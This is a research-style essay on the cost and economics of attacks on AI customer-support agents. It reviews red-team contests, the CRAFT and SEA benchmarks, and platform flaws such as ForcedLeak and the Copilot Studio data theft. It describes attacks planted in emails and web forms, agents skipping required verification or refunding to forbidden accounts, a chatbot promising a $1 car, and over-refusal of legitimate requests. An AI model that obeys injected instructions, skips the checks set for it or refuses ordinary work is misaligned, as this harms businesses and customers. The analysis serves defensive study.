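Suppose that half of a company's support scenarios never fail and the other half fail in 10% of attacks. The attacker's average success rate is 5%. Using 5% in the formula for independent attempts gives a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at the same scenario. The true chance for a randomly chosen scenario is about 50%, because 50 attempts almost always produce a success, but only in the half of scenarios that can fail.

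| Attempts at one scenario | Formula using the 5% average | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The error always runs in this direction. If p is the success rate and varies between scenarios, and E{ } means the average over them, then

E{1 − (1 − p)^N} ≤ 1 − (1 − E{p})^N

The two sides are equal for a single attempt, or if every scenario has the same success rate. Otherwise, the formula overstates how much repetition increases the chance of success.

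The Opus 4.6 results suggest that some scenarios were much harder to break than others. If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success in every scenario, an attacker would have had a 99% chance of succeeding within 24 attempts. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Both percentages would fit a test of 14 scenarios in which attacks succeeded in 11 without safeguards and eight with them, and failed in the rest through all 200 attempts. Fable 5.1's results are closer to what a uniform success rate would predict, which is about 1.5% after 15 attempts. Gray Swan measured 1.0%, although rounding makes the comparison rough at such small numbers.

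An attacker can still find the weak scenarios and concentrate on them. In the example, he cannot tell in advance which scenarios are weak, so he tries each one and gives up on it after 22 refusals. At the earlier hypothetical 10 cents per chat, he spends $2.20 on each strong scenario and succeeds in 90% of the weak ones. In the weak scenarios he has found, each further success takes ten attempts on average, instead of the 20 that the 5% figure implies.

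It also means that a company can halve attackers' average success rate, from 5% to 2.5%, in two ways that are not equally useful. It can cut the failure rate of each weak scenario from 10% to 5%, but an attacker who tries any one of them 50 times still has a 92% chance of getting through. Or it can stop half of the weak scenarios from failing at all, so that repeated attempts at those no longer work.

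### IBM's simulated airline and shop

The contests cover many jobs that don't involve customers. Nakash and colleagues, whose team of AI attackers was mentioned earlier, tested customer-service agents specifically.

The attacking team, called CRAFT, consists of four language-model agents. One identifies the rules that block a request, another plans a false story, a third lists facts the customer should withhold, and the fourth holds the conversation for up to 30 turns. The researchers gave CRAFT 20 requests that a simulated airline's rules forbid, such as cancelling a ticket that does not qualify, and ran each request four times. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the attacker and the support agent, CRAFT succeeded in 70% of conversations.

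Much of this success did not depend on manipulation, since simulated customers who asked for the same things without any strategy got them 42.5% of the time. An airline using that agent would lose money to ordinary customers who kept asking for refunds, even if no criminals targeted it.

The researchers also built a simulated shop whose agent had to authenticate customers before doing anything sensitive, and had a tool for doing so. GPT-4o did far better in this test, with CRAFT getting past the rule in three of 120 conversations (2.5%). CRAFT succeeded more often against other models, reaching 31.7% with Qwen2.5.

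Nakash and colleagues measured repetition by asking how often at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c out of n recorded runs of a request succeeded, their estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success.

With GPT-4o as the agent, allowing four attempts instead of one raised the attacker's success rate from 70% to 85% at the airline and from 2.5% to 6.7% at the shop. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have reached 99% and 9.6%. They were lower, again because some requests failed much more often than others. At the airline, three of the 20 requests failed on all four attempts. At the shop, all three successes came from two of the 30 requests, so repeating the other 28 gained the attacker nothing.

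The large difference between the airline and the shop probably comes from what the attacker had to lie about. At the airline, CRAFT could claim the customer had bought insurance or fallen ill, and the agent often accepted this without checking. At the shop, the rule required the agent to run a check whatever the customer said. The test did not include an attacker who had bought a victim's real details and could pass that check.

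When the researchers repeated the relevant rules to the agent before each of its replies, single attempts succeeded less often. But CRAFT still succeeded within four attempts more than 80% of the time, averaged over the five models.

These results are a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026, because the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. CRAFT also had the company's full policy, which most outsiders would not have. Without the component that analysed the policy, its success rate at the airline fell from 70% to 55%. But unlike a human attacker, who would learn from one conversation to the next, CRAFT did not.

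### Attack plans written by people and by models

A more recent experiment, *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), tests how much of an attack a model can automate. It gives personal AI agents, which handle messages and payments for their owners, access to simulated phones, bank accounts and shops. The attacker poses as someone such as the owner's mother and tries to get the agent to send money or reveal a password. The benchmark has 320 attacks, half in Chinese and half in English.

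People wrote the plan for each of these attacks with advice from anti-fraud specialists, spending about an hour on each. Against Qwen3-8B, a small model, the human-written plans succeeded 84.3% of the time. He and colleagues then had three models write plans, and the best of these succeeded 31.3% of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 conducted the conversation in all the attacks, including those that people had planned, so the study does not compare human fraudsters with AI ones. The model adjusted its approach as the agent replied, for instance by turning to emotional pressure after a refusal. The study therefore shows that a model can do the talking, which is the part of social engineering that Herley assumed would always take human time.

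The gap of 53 percentage points also overstates how bad models are at planning. The models that wrote plans received only the type of application and the level of difficulty. Their plans failed partly because they mentioned facts that were not in the owner's profile, which the human planners had designed their stories around. The plans also involved asking for too much money too soon, a real weakness that practice might correct. Asking a model once for a plan is a weak test of what automation can do, since GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for successful attacks, did much better than people at a different task.

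Stronger models resisted much better than Qwen3-8B. In Chinese, human-written plans succeeded 16.9% of the time against GPT-6 and 18.1% against GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 rate is far higher than the 0.05% OpenAI reports for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, probably only partly because GPT-5.6 Sol is newer. OpenAI's test measures whether a user can override the model's instructions, whereas the attacker in He and colleagues' test tells a lie that would make the request reasonable if it were true.

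An agent that resists one of these tactics may not resist the other. When the attacker also told the agent to ignore its safety rules, success against GPT-5.4 rose from 18.1% to 68.8%, while success against Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 35.0% to 15.6%. He and colleagues suggest that the crude instruction made Opus more cautious. Attacks on GPT-5.4 also succeeded 43.1% of the time in English, more than twice the rate in Chinese. An attacker whose model writes fluently in both languages can use whichever works better, while a human caller can use only the languages they speak well.

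Some differences between personal agents and support agents should make a personal agent harder to manipulate, and others should make it easier. A personal agent works for the victim and has no duty to serve strangers, so it ought to be more suspicious than a support agent, whose job is to help whoever writes in. But it also has reason to react quickly to a relative in trouble, an appeal that should matter less to a company. And it often has to check a story by phoning a family member, while a support agent can compare a caller's answers with the company's records.

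The finding that applies most directly to customer support is that the personal agents seldom verified claims, although their standard instructions told them to verify suspicious requests through an independent channel before acting. On average, the models in the main Chinese test verified only about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked, and none verified more than 32%. If a company writes its identity check into the model's instructions and relies on the model to carry it out, the model could likewise skip the check.

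A model can also keep the attack success rate low by refusing legitimate requests. GPT-5.4 was one of the hardest models to deceive in Chinese, but it refused 45% of legitimate requests in that language. A support desk that turned away so many honest customers would be of little use, so companies may not be able to use a model in the configuration that best resists deception.

### What an automated conversation costs

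Developers charge for language models by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. An attacker's model normally rereads its instructions and the whole conversation before each reply, so long conversations cost disproportionately more than short ones. If the instructions are S tokens long, each message is m tokens long and the support agent speaks first, then over T exchanges the model reads

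T·S + m·T²

tokens in total, and writes m·T. With 2,000 tokens of instructions and messages of 100 tokens, a chat of five exchanges takes 12,500 tokens of reading and 500 of writing. A conversation of 30 exchanges, the limit in IBM's tests, takes 150,000 and 3,000.

The prices in this table are round-number assumptions meant to cover small, medium and large commercial models in late 2026. They do not come from any developer's price list.

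| Price per million tokens read / written | 5 exchanges | 30 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.15 cents | 1.7 cents |
| $1 / $5 | 1.5 cents | 16.5 cents |
| $5 / $25 | 7.5 cents | 82.5 cents |

The earlier hypothetical price of 10 cents per chat is within this range. The real cost would be higher if the model reasons at length before replying, and lower if the developer discounts text that the model has already processed. The company pays for the support agent's side of the conversation.

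One measured cost is roughly consistent with these estimates. The 2025 contest's researchers spent about $1,000 on computing to test whether attacks transferred between models. They do not give the number of runs, but if they ran each of the 4,700 selected attacks once on each of the 19 models, each run cost about 1.1 cents.

At one minute per exchange and $12 an hour, a person's time costs $1 for the short chat and $6 for the long one. At the middle price, a model costs between 1/36 and 1/67 as much for the same work. The next table gives the cost per success at three measured success rates, assuming a model and a person are equally persuasive.

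| Success rate | Model, 5 exchanges | Model, 30 exchanges | Person, 5 exchanges | Person, 30 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (forbidden actions, 2025 contest) | $0.36 | $3.93 | $24 | $143 |
| 2.5% (IBM's identity rule, GPT-4o) | $0.60 | $6.60 | $40 | $240 |
| 0.05% (direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol) | $30 | $330 | $2,000 | $12,000 |

If a stolen account again leaves the attacker $60 after monetisation, a person working by hand would profit only from short chats, and only at the two higher success rates. A model would profit in every case except long conversations with an agent as resistant as GPT-5.6 Sol. Against such an agent, whether an attack is profitable depends on whether a five-exchange chat is long enough for a fair attempt. No published test reports success rates by conversation length.

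Paying a person to plan the attack can still be worthwhile. An hour of planning costs $12 at the same wage, and a long conversation costs 16.5 cents. At the success rates He and colleagues measured on Qwen3-8B, each success with a model-written plan costs 53 cents, and a human-written plan becomes cheaper per success once the attacker has used it on about 43 targets. The plan would have to work on people it was not written for. This is plausible because human-written plans still succeeded 72.5% of the time at the easiest level, where the attacker knew almost nothing about the victim. It is probably most efficient for a person to write one good plan and a model to use it many times.

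These figures cover only the conversation. If the attacker also has to buy personal details at $2 per target, as in the earlier example, an attack with a 2.5% success rate loses money even if the conversation is free.

Falling prices therefore help an attacker only where the conversation is the main cost. A tenfold price cut would lower the cost per success of long conversations with an agent like GPT-5.6 Sol from $330 to $33, low enough to profit from a $60 account. Developers have cut prices by that much before, as Carlini and colleagues noted, but a model ten times cheaper might also be less persuasive.

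Models can also collect background on a victim cheaply, but this material is better suited to deceiving people than to passing identity checks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) used models to write over 18,000 phishing emails from the public Instagram posts of 200 people. Ten to 15 posts per person were enough, and volunteers found the emails less suspicious than real phishing emails. Nobody sent the emails to the 200 people, so the study does not show how many would have fallen for them. A typical email used only one or two true facts, such as a hobby or a recent trip, and the model made up most of the remaining names and details. Invented details may not bother someone reading an email, but a company that checks a date of birth against its records would reject a made-up one.

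### How contests differ from crime

Contestants in 2025 made about 900 attempts each and won $86 on average. If each attempt took one minute, they earned less than $6 an hour. Many presumably entered for practice, reputation or fun. A criminal trying to make a living would have stopped sooner or looked for a more profitable target. The contest therefore shows what happens when people keep trying for longer than the money justifies.

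The contestants had no reason to fear arrest, and the organisers did not ban them for attacking the agents. A real company can close an account, block an address or call the police, each of which makes the next attempt harder or riskier. A contestant who fails 28 times before succeeding loses half an hour, but a criminal may use up 28 accounts or alert somebody who then fixes the weakness.

Contestants also earned money from prizes, not from selling what they obtained. The organisers paid for a success whether the agent had revealed a medical record, deleted a calendar or written a passage in a forbidden language, and most of these would be worthless to a thief. The $2.77 in prizes per success is what the organisers spent to motivate contestants, so it can't be used to estimate what an attacker would earn. The prize rules also rewarded the number and speed of successes, which gave contestants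 a reason to collect easy ones.

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, contestants could read the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is often more than a criminal would know. The researchers regard their figures as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, and they did not test attacks that develop over several turns.

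However, the 2025 contest set a stricter standard for some attacks than a criminal would. In some tasks the agent had to break a rule knowingly, so the organisers did not want to count cases in which the contestant had tricked it into believing the action was allowed. For example, an agent selling insulin had to charge no more than $35 a vial, but one contestant persuaded it that the vials were ten times as concentrated as usual, so $350 was a fair price. The automatic judge marked this as a success, but the researchers list it as a false positive. A fraudster would count it as a success, since social engineering works by deceiving the agent about the facts. The contest may therefore undercount the attacks that matter most to a support desk.

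Newer contests are closer to real conditions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's indirect-attack contest since late 2025. It also describes a three-week bounty against the software that companies use to run their agents, and calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind.

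## Attacks that work on many companies using the same support software

A criminal who gets past one company's AI support agent can look for other companies with the same weakness. Many companies rent a language model from one of a few developers and build their agent on a platform, a service where they write the instructions and choose the tools. Ready-made links called connectors let the agent use the company's email or customer database. A flaw in a model, platform or connector can affect every company that uses it. In the red-team contests, attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. Companies on the same platform can be even more alike, because the platform may also give them the same tools, default settings and access keys.

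### Spreading the fixed cost

Suppose a method costs F to find and works at M companies. The attacker's cost per company is then

F/M + c

where c is the marginal cost of one more company, which covers finding its agent, adjusting the script and paying for the chats.

Suppose an attack method costs $8,000 to develop, the bounty Microsoft paid in 2025 for a way to hijack a customer service agent. The other numbers continue the earlier invented example, in which a chat costs 10 cents, 3% of chats succeed and each success leaves $60 after monetisation. If a small company stops the attack after 500 chats, the attacker has made $900 from 15 successes and spent $50 on chats and another $50 on finding the agent and adjusting the script. The remaining $800 is a tenth of the development cost, so developing the method for this company alone would lose money. Spread across 200 such companies, the development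 cost is $40 each.

| | One company | 200 companies, all usable | 200 companies, 40 usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per usable company (F/M) | $8,000 | $40 | $200 |
| Marginal cost (c) | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Money wasted on unusable companies, per usable one | $0 | $0 | $200 |
| Takings after monetisation | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| Profit per usable company | −$7,200 | $760 | $400 |
| Total profit | −$7,200 | $152,000 | $16,000 |

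If the method works at every company, the attacker recovers the fixed cost at the tenth. In the last column, he still makes a profit even though he spends $50 on each unusable company before finding out that he can't use it. To avoid a loss, he would need at least 22 of the 200 companies to be usable.

A small company used to be fairly safe from this kind of attack because attackers couldn't make enough from it to recover the cost of studying the company. Its small size protects it much less if it uses the same support software as 199 other companies.

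### Hijacking a copy of McKinsey's agent

The $8,000 went to Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. *AgentFlayer* describes how Zenity's researchers copied a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Microsoft had featured the original in a video on YouTube. The agent read emails from anyone, looked up the customer's details and forwarded the request to the right employee. The researchers emailed their copy and told it to send them its data, which it did without any employee clicking on anything. This is close to ordinary social engineering of a support desk, since the attacker writes in as a customer would.

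The copy leaked an internal file and dozens of customer records from a connected Salesforce database. Zenity describes this as exfiltrating the company's entire customer database, but one email could hold only a limited number of records, so stealing all of a large company's customer records would have taken repeated requests.

The number of organisations that could be attacked this way is uncertain. Zenity's *Preventing AI Agents from Going Rogue* cites a Microsoft figure of over 230,000 organisations using Copilot Studio, but many of their agents serve only employees. The number of internet-facing agents is a better guide. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* puts it at over 3,000, though one company may run several. Zenity attacked only its own copy and reports no criminal use of the method.

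### ForcedLeak

In July 2025 another security company, Noma, found a weakness in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, and named it ForcedLeak. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) describes how an attacker could hide instructions in a public web form for potential customers. If an employee later asked the agent about that entry, the agent would also follow the hidden instructions and send customer data to a web address the attacker controlled.

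Salesforce's software would send data only to web addresses on an approved list, but the registration of one had lapsed. According to The Hacker News (2025), anyone could have bought that address for as little as $5. The purchase was a small part of the attack's fixed cost, since Noma also had to work out what the agent would accept, where to put the instructions and how the software restricted outgoing data. But an attacker would pay for the address only once, however many companies they attacked.

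ForcedLeak exposed the sales and contact records that the agent could read. It affected any organisation that used Agentforce with the web form switched on, but Noma and Salesforce do not seem to have published how many did. The attacker needed an employee at each company to ask the agent about the form entry. Salesforce declined to tell The Register (2025) whether anyone had abused the flaw, so the lack of known victims is weaker evidence that nobody exploited it than in Zenity's case.

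### Drift and the stolen tokens

In August 2025, attackers reached hundreds of companies through Drift, an AI chat agent made by the software company Salesloft, without manipulating the agent. Drift talks to potential customers, and companies that use it often connect it to their Salesforce database with access tokens, which let one service use another without a password.

The attackers first got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, where it kept its code, between March and June 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that they then entered Drift's cloud systems and took its customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that they used the tokens to export large amounts of data from the customers' Salesforce systems from 8 August until at least 18 August. The data included support cases and user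 records, which the attackers searched for passwords and keys to other systems. They also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

Google told CyberScoop that over 700 organisations were potentially affected (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). Salesforce said "a small number of customers" were, and by September only 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). These figures are compatible, because some of the 700 may have lost nothing and others may not have disclosed that they were affected.

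The Drift breach fits the formula closely. One break-in at Salesloft gave the attackers access to every connected customer, and they then used a script to export the data. If the break-in had taken a hypothetical $100,000 of skilled work, the fixed cost would have been about $143 for each of 700 organisations.

But the Drift thefts are not evidence that AI support agents are easy to deceive, because the attackers did not need to chat with one. A language model that resisted every manipulation would not have stopped them. It is also unknown whether the thefts made money. When Google published its findings, its incident response team had not seen anyone use the stolen passwords and keys.

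### Repairing every customer at once

A shared platform also helps defenders. On 20 August 2025 Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, and Google said the attacks stopped. Customers still had to replace any passwords the attackers had copied, but they did not each have to find and close the security gap.

When many companies use the same platform, one flaw can expose all of them, but the vendor can also fix it for many of them at once. In October 2025, the security company AppOmni discovered that ServiceNow, which many large companies use for their internal help desks, had given every customer's system the same secret key for certain AI connections. With that key and an employee's email address, an outsider could impersonate the employee and get an AI agent to create an administrator account. The agent also had the same identifier at every company, so the method would have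 needed almost no adjustment. ServiceNow repaired most of the systems it hosts within a week, without those customers having to do anything, but companies that ran the software themselves had to install the update. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

Other central repairs took longer.

| Platform and finder | Reported | Repaired | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
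| Copilot Studio (Zenity) | 21 February 2025 | 24 April 2025 | 62 |
| Agentforce (Noma) | 28 July 2025 | 8 September 2025 | 42 |
| ServiceNow (AppOmni) | 23 October 2025 | 30 October 2025 | 7 |
| Copilot Studio (Capsule Security) | 24 November 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 52 |

These periods began when a researcher reported the flaw. A criminal would not report it, so the platform would first have to notice the attack. If the attacker in the earlier example worked through ten companies a day, he would finish all 200 in 20 days, well before three of these four repairs. A repair after seven days would stop him after 70 companies. He would still have made $48,000 if the method worked at all 70, but $400 if it worked at one in five.

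A central fix may also cover only one version of an attack. Zenity's tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly added a filter for malicious instructions, and Zenity warned that other wordings would get through. Evidence from 2026 supports this warning. In April, CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) described new flaws that Capsule Security had found in Copilot Studio and Agentforce. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that outsiders could again steal company data through public forms, and that Microsoft and Salesforce both issued patches. But according to Claw Times, Microsoft's patch did not fully prevent the theft. Salesforce said it had fixed the specific scenario, and it made human confirmation the default when an agent acts by email.

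Central fixes have not ended these attacks, but they make attackers pay for new methods more often. If a platform blocks a method after it has been used on 20 companies instead of 200, the attacker's fixed cost per company is ten times higher.

The platform's operator could also compare chats across customers, which no single customer can do. In the example, each company receives 500 suspicious chats, while the operator could see 100,000 similar ones. If it recognised the script after the first 500 and blocked it everywhere, the attacker would lose $7,200. It is much less clear whether operators do this. Outside researchers found all four flaws in the table, and Salesloft issued its first alert about Drift 11 days after the thefts began. No operator seems to have published figures on attacks it detected at one customer and then blocked at the rest.

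### Why a method may not transfer

Two companies on the same platform can give their agents different tools, so an attack that works on one may fail on the other. In December 2025 the security company Tenable tested a travel-booking agent built in Copilot Studio and got it to change a price from $1,000 to $0. This worked because the agent had a tool for editing the record containing the price. The same messages would not work on an agent that can only answer questions about opening hours.

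Zenity's attack on the McKinsey copy also depended on details specific to that agent. The researchers had to get the agent to reveal the names of its files and tools before they could ask for the data. An attacker would have to repeat this step at each company, though it probably wouldn't add much work if the agent answers readily. Letting only known addresses trigger the agent would have stopped the attack as Zenity carried it out.

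A company's instructions and identity checks also affect whether an attack works. The simulated airline and shop used the same model, but IBM's attackers did far better against the airline than against the shop, whose rules required an identity check. This suggests that an attacker can't reliably predict whether a method will work on a company just from knowing which platform it uses.

Finding out can be easy, however. *Total Recon* (Efrat and Ben Chaim, 2026) describes how Zenity found tens of thousands of publicly reachable agents on several platforms, including Microsoft's and OpenAI's. Many were easy to enumerate because their web addresses were predictable, and thousands required no authentication. An attacker can therefore try the method on many companies and continue with those where it works. Nobody seems to have measured the share of companies where it would work, and in the earlier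 example that share determines whether the attacker makes $152,000 or loses money.

### Attackers who avoid work

Research on ordinary software attacks suggests that criminals use far fewer weaknesses than they could. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, explain this by the fixed cost of developing an exploit, a working method of attacking a software flaw. Once an attacker has one exploit, a second is worth its cost only if it opens enough new systems or the first has stopped paying. In their model, the best time to introduce a new exploit is

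T* = (1/δ) · log[ C/r − δ/(λ + δ) · ΔN ]

Here C is the cost of developing the exploit, r the revenue from each system, ΔN the number of additional systems it could reach, λ the rate at which owners patch their systems, and δ the attacker's discount rate, or how strongly he prefers money now to money later. The attacker waits longer when C is higher and less when r or ΔN is higher. If a new exploit costs almost nothing, he has no reason to wait and may use any weakness at any time, as traditional security models assume.

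Allodi and colleagues tested the model on attacks that Symantec's security software had recorded on more than a million computers for up to three years. Each of their 2.3 million observations describes a pair of successive attacks, the time between them, and the number of machines that received both. Attackers usually deployed only one exploit for each version of a program, and they preferred flaws that were easy to exploit. The next attack became more likely to target a new flaw than the old one only after around 800 days. Even when two attacks came 1,000 days apart, they used the same exploit about 20% of the time.

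The study's data date from 2013 or earlier and cover software flaws, not deception. Its simplest regressions explain only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Attackers may have been slow because few people could write exploits, not because they avoided the work, though Allodi and colleagues think the busy underground market in exploits makes this unlikely.

Cheap probing through chat weakens the result under either explanation, because it lowers the cost of finding a new method and lets less skilled people look for one. The earlier example corresponds loosely to a C of $8,000 and an r of $800 per company, so a new method costs as much as ten companies bring in. If an attacker could find one for $500 by trying different stories in a chat window, the money from a single company would cover the cost.

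The one exception in the Symantec data supports the same conclusion. Attackers used two exploits against the same version of Internet Explorer, but the code for one was essentially a rearranged copy of the other. Many new attacks on AI support agents are likewise old ones with the wording changed. Finding a new method that works against one of the most resistant models may still be expensive, so the original result should hold up better in that case.

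Central repair complicates the prediction. Allodi and colleagues cite research in which owners took more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable systems, and the systems still unpatched keep an old exploit profitable. On a hosted platform, one fix may protect every company, so an old method can stop working everywhere on the same day. A new method can be lost just as quickly, which makes it less attractive to develop. In the formula, faster patching lengthens the wait for a new exploit. Attackers on a well-maintained platform should therefore favour methods that are cheap enough to abandon once they are patched.

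Attackers are likely to keep reusing whatever works. The Instagram attackers copied one method from Telegram and used it until Meta disabled the tool. The thieves who stole from Drift's customers used stolen tokens, a familiar technique, in the same year that Zenity and Noma showed how to manipulate agents on two large platforms. Google told SecurityWeek at the time that such manipulation was rarely seen outside research. Google was defending its own product, and a company may never learn that its agent sent data to a stranger, but the known cases from 2025 are consistent with attackers putting off learning a new method while an old one still works.

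## Small-value abuse: free computing, discounts and refunds

If an attempt costs only a few cents, people will probably start trying to get things that were never worth a phone call, such as a discount or a refund on a box of fruit. Many of them are ordinary customers using their own accounts, so they don't need to impersonate anyone.

### A car for one dollar

In December 2023, Chris White, a musician and software engineer, noticed while looking at cars on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, that its chatbot ran on ChatGPT. He asked it for a computer program, and it wrote one. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) describes how his screenshots spread and other people began trying to make the chatbot act against the dealer's interests. One of them, Chris Bakke, got it to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The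 agreement was not binding, although the chatbot called it "a legally binding offer", according to Futurism.

As far as anyone knows, Bakke never got a car. The chatbot could agree to a price, but a person at the dealership would have had to hand over the keys. His post got over 20 million views, by Colombia One's count. Other visitors kept trying for hours and mostly failed, according to the head of Fullpath, the company that supplied the chatbot. Business Insider checked some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused. Fullpath noticed the unusual traffic through an automatic alert and quickly switched off that dealer's chatbot. Journalists at Motor1 tried to buy a Ford Bronco for $1 in the same way and failed.

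A smaller discount would have been a more realistic fraud, because a busy salesperson might honour it without asking where it came from. The Decoder reports that another user, Colin Fraser, posed as a manager and talked the price of a used Chevrolet down from $18,633 to $17,300, a discount of about 7%.

Tests that count promises are therefore a poor measure of profit. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, sent 100 manipulative requests for undeserved concessions to five language models playing support agents. The requests succeeded about 56% of the time in airline support, but only 13% to 17% of the time at a car dealer and a shopping hotline. The agents had no tools, so these percentages measure how often a model agreed to a request, as the Chevrolet chatbot did. Two of the five models also did the scoring, and they judged only the agents' first replies.

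*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal post, argues that courts should hold businesses to what their chatbots say. It cites an anonymous Reddit user who wrote in February 2026 that a chat assistant had invented an 80% discount and a customer had then placed an order for more than £8,000. If courts routinely enforced such offers, attackers would earn more from invented discounts even if the chatbots became no easier to fool.

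### Support chatbots as free AI

White's computer program was worth less than a car, but he could use it immediately, without the dealership having to honour anything. *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), an article on CIO.com, a site for technology managers, describes people using support chatbots as free general-purpose AI. Users had persuaded Amazon's chatbot to write code and give a recipe for spaghetti bolognese, and CIO.com reproduced this. A similar screenshot of a chatbot from the restaurant chain Chipotle may be fake, since the company says somebody made it in Photoshop.

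The article's main figures are estimates by one security practitioner, Nik Kale. He says a normal enquiry uses 200 to 300 tokens and a coding request uses more than 2,000, at roughly ten times the cost. At the late-2026 text prices assumed earlier, the extra 1,750 or so tokens would cost the company about 0.09 cents on a small model, 0.9 cents on a medium one and 4.4 cents on a large one.

The tenfold ratio is probably too high for the whole bill, because the model also processes the company's instructions in every chat. If these are 2,000 tokens long, a normal enquiry on the medium model costs about 0.3 cents and a coding request about 1.2 cents, so the ratio is less than four.

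Kale and others in the article warn that such requests could make up 5% or more of a chatbot's traffic, but that share is hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured it. At 5%, a company with a million chats a month would pay only about $440 extra on the medium model and $2,200 on the large one. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, doubts that the cost will "break the bank", because most large organisations pay a flat rate or run their own models.

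The user also gains very little. A minute of the user's time is worth 20 cents at $12 an hour, and spending it coaxing a support chatbot into writing code saves about a cent of computing. Justin St-Maurice, an adviser at Info-Tech Research Group, asks why anyone would bother when ChatGPT has free accounts. Kale replies that free accounts have usage limits and many support chatbots don't. That may explain some of the use, but people probably do it mostly for fun or convenience.

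A script could make taking free computing from a chatbot worthwhile, because the user wouldn't have to do the work by hand. Brejlová's *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* reports a demonstration in Prague by Chema Alonso, a vice-president at the internet company Cloudflare. A comic shop's chatbot refused his direct request for code, but wrote the code when he combined the request with a question about comics. Alonso then showed how someone could offer the chatbot's computing to other users. On the medium model, a million requests of 2,000 tokens would cost the shop $10,000. The reseller would earn less, since few people would pay full price for a service that might disappear the next day. The prediction of "HUGE" losses from deliberate overuse in the blog post *Let's burn some tokens* is a guess.

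### Refunds for damage that never happened

Refunds are worth more than free computing, and the customer often keeps the goods as well. According to Practical Ecommerce, merchants may let buyers keep cheap or perishable products because shipping and inspecting a return would cost more than the product is worth. A photograph of the damage then has to serve as proof. De Ceukelaire's tests included forging a company's approval of a refund, but a customer can instead use an image generator to fake the photograph.

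For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 people who handle refund disputes for Chinese merchants and shopping platforms. The interviewees described pictures of mouldy durians, cracked shoes and snapped phone cases. One merchant had found the same altered photo in claims against four shops. Another pointed out that customers still have the product if their claim fails, so they have little reason not to try.

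A false claim can be worthwhile even for cheap goods. If making a picture and filing a claim takes five minutes, it costs $1 at the same hourly wage. For an item worth 100 yuan (about $14), one claim in 14 must succeed to break even, as long as the customer wanted the item anyway and nobody punishes failed claims. Asia Business Daily's *Anyone Can Tell These Photos Are Strange* reports that these claims often involve products priced below 100 yuan.

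Some people make, or try to make, a living this way. A court in Hengshan, in China's Hunan province, convicted a man of fraud for obtaining more than 100 refunds with AI-generated pictures of rotten fruit. 肖 (2026), in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, a report for the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, says the fruit was worth over 16,000 yuan (about $2,300) and that he resold it. That is at most about 160 yuan per order, and he presumably sold the fruit for less than the shops had charged.

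An online summary, *Chinese Man Sentenced for Using AI-Generated Rotten Fruit Images for E-Commerce Fraud*, adds that he used 75 phones and was sentenced to a year in prison. If the phone count is right, he used each phone for only one or two orders on average. The pictures cost him almost nothing, but he seems to have needed a steady supply of accounts that did not appear to belong to a repeat claimant.

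Other fraudsters sell courses in refund tricks, and they earn money even if their students' claims fail. 快科技's *AI造假骗单坑哭无数商家 微信警告：后果比你想得严重* (2026) describes these courses, as well as gangs that register accounts in bulk and divide up the work of faking evidence and filing claims.

An AI support agent can also help a thief by sending a refund to the wrong account. In a test in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to refund a credit card purchase to a PayPal account, although its instructions forbade this. Someone who had bought the goods with a stolen card could use such a refund to turn the card into cash. Making an unrelated, legitimate request first may also help an attacker, since agents in *TACT-Bench* failed more often when the simulated customer had done so in the same conversation.

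### Customers and organised fraudsters compared

The cent figures in this table assume the medium model.

| | Gain per success | Cost of another attempt | Monetisation | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding help from a support chatbot | About 1 cent | A minute of typing | None, if the user wanted the code | About 1 cent |
| Discount promised by a chatbot | Nothing, unless the company honours it | Minutes or hours of chat | The company has to accept the order | Nothing, or the discount |
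| False damage claim by an ordinary customer | The price of the item | A fake picture and some risk to the customer's account | None, if the customer wanted the item | The goods and delivery |
| False damage claims by organised fraudsters | What the goods resell for | A fake picture, a fresh account and money tied up until the refund | Finding buyers for the goods | The goods and delivery |

Monetisation cost, the main limit on profit in the account takeover example, is almost zero for an ordinary customer, but one household can use only a limited amount of fruit. An organised fraudster can claim for far more, but has to resell the goods and keep finding new accounts.

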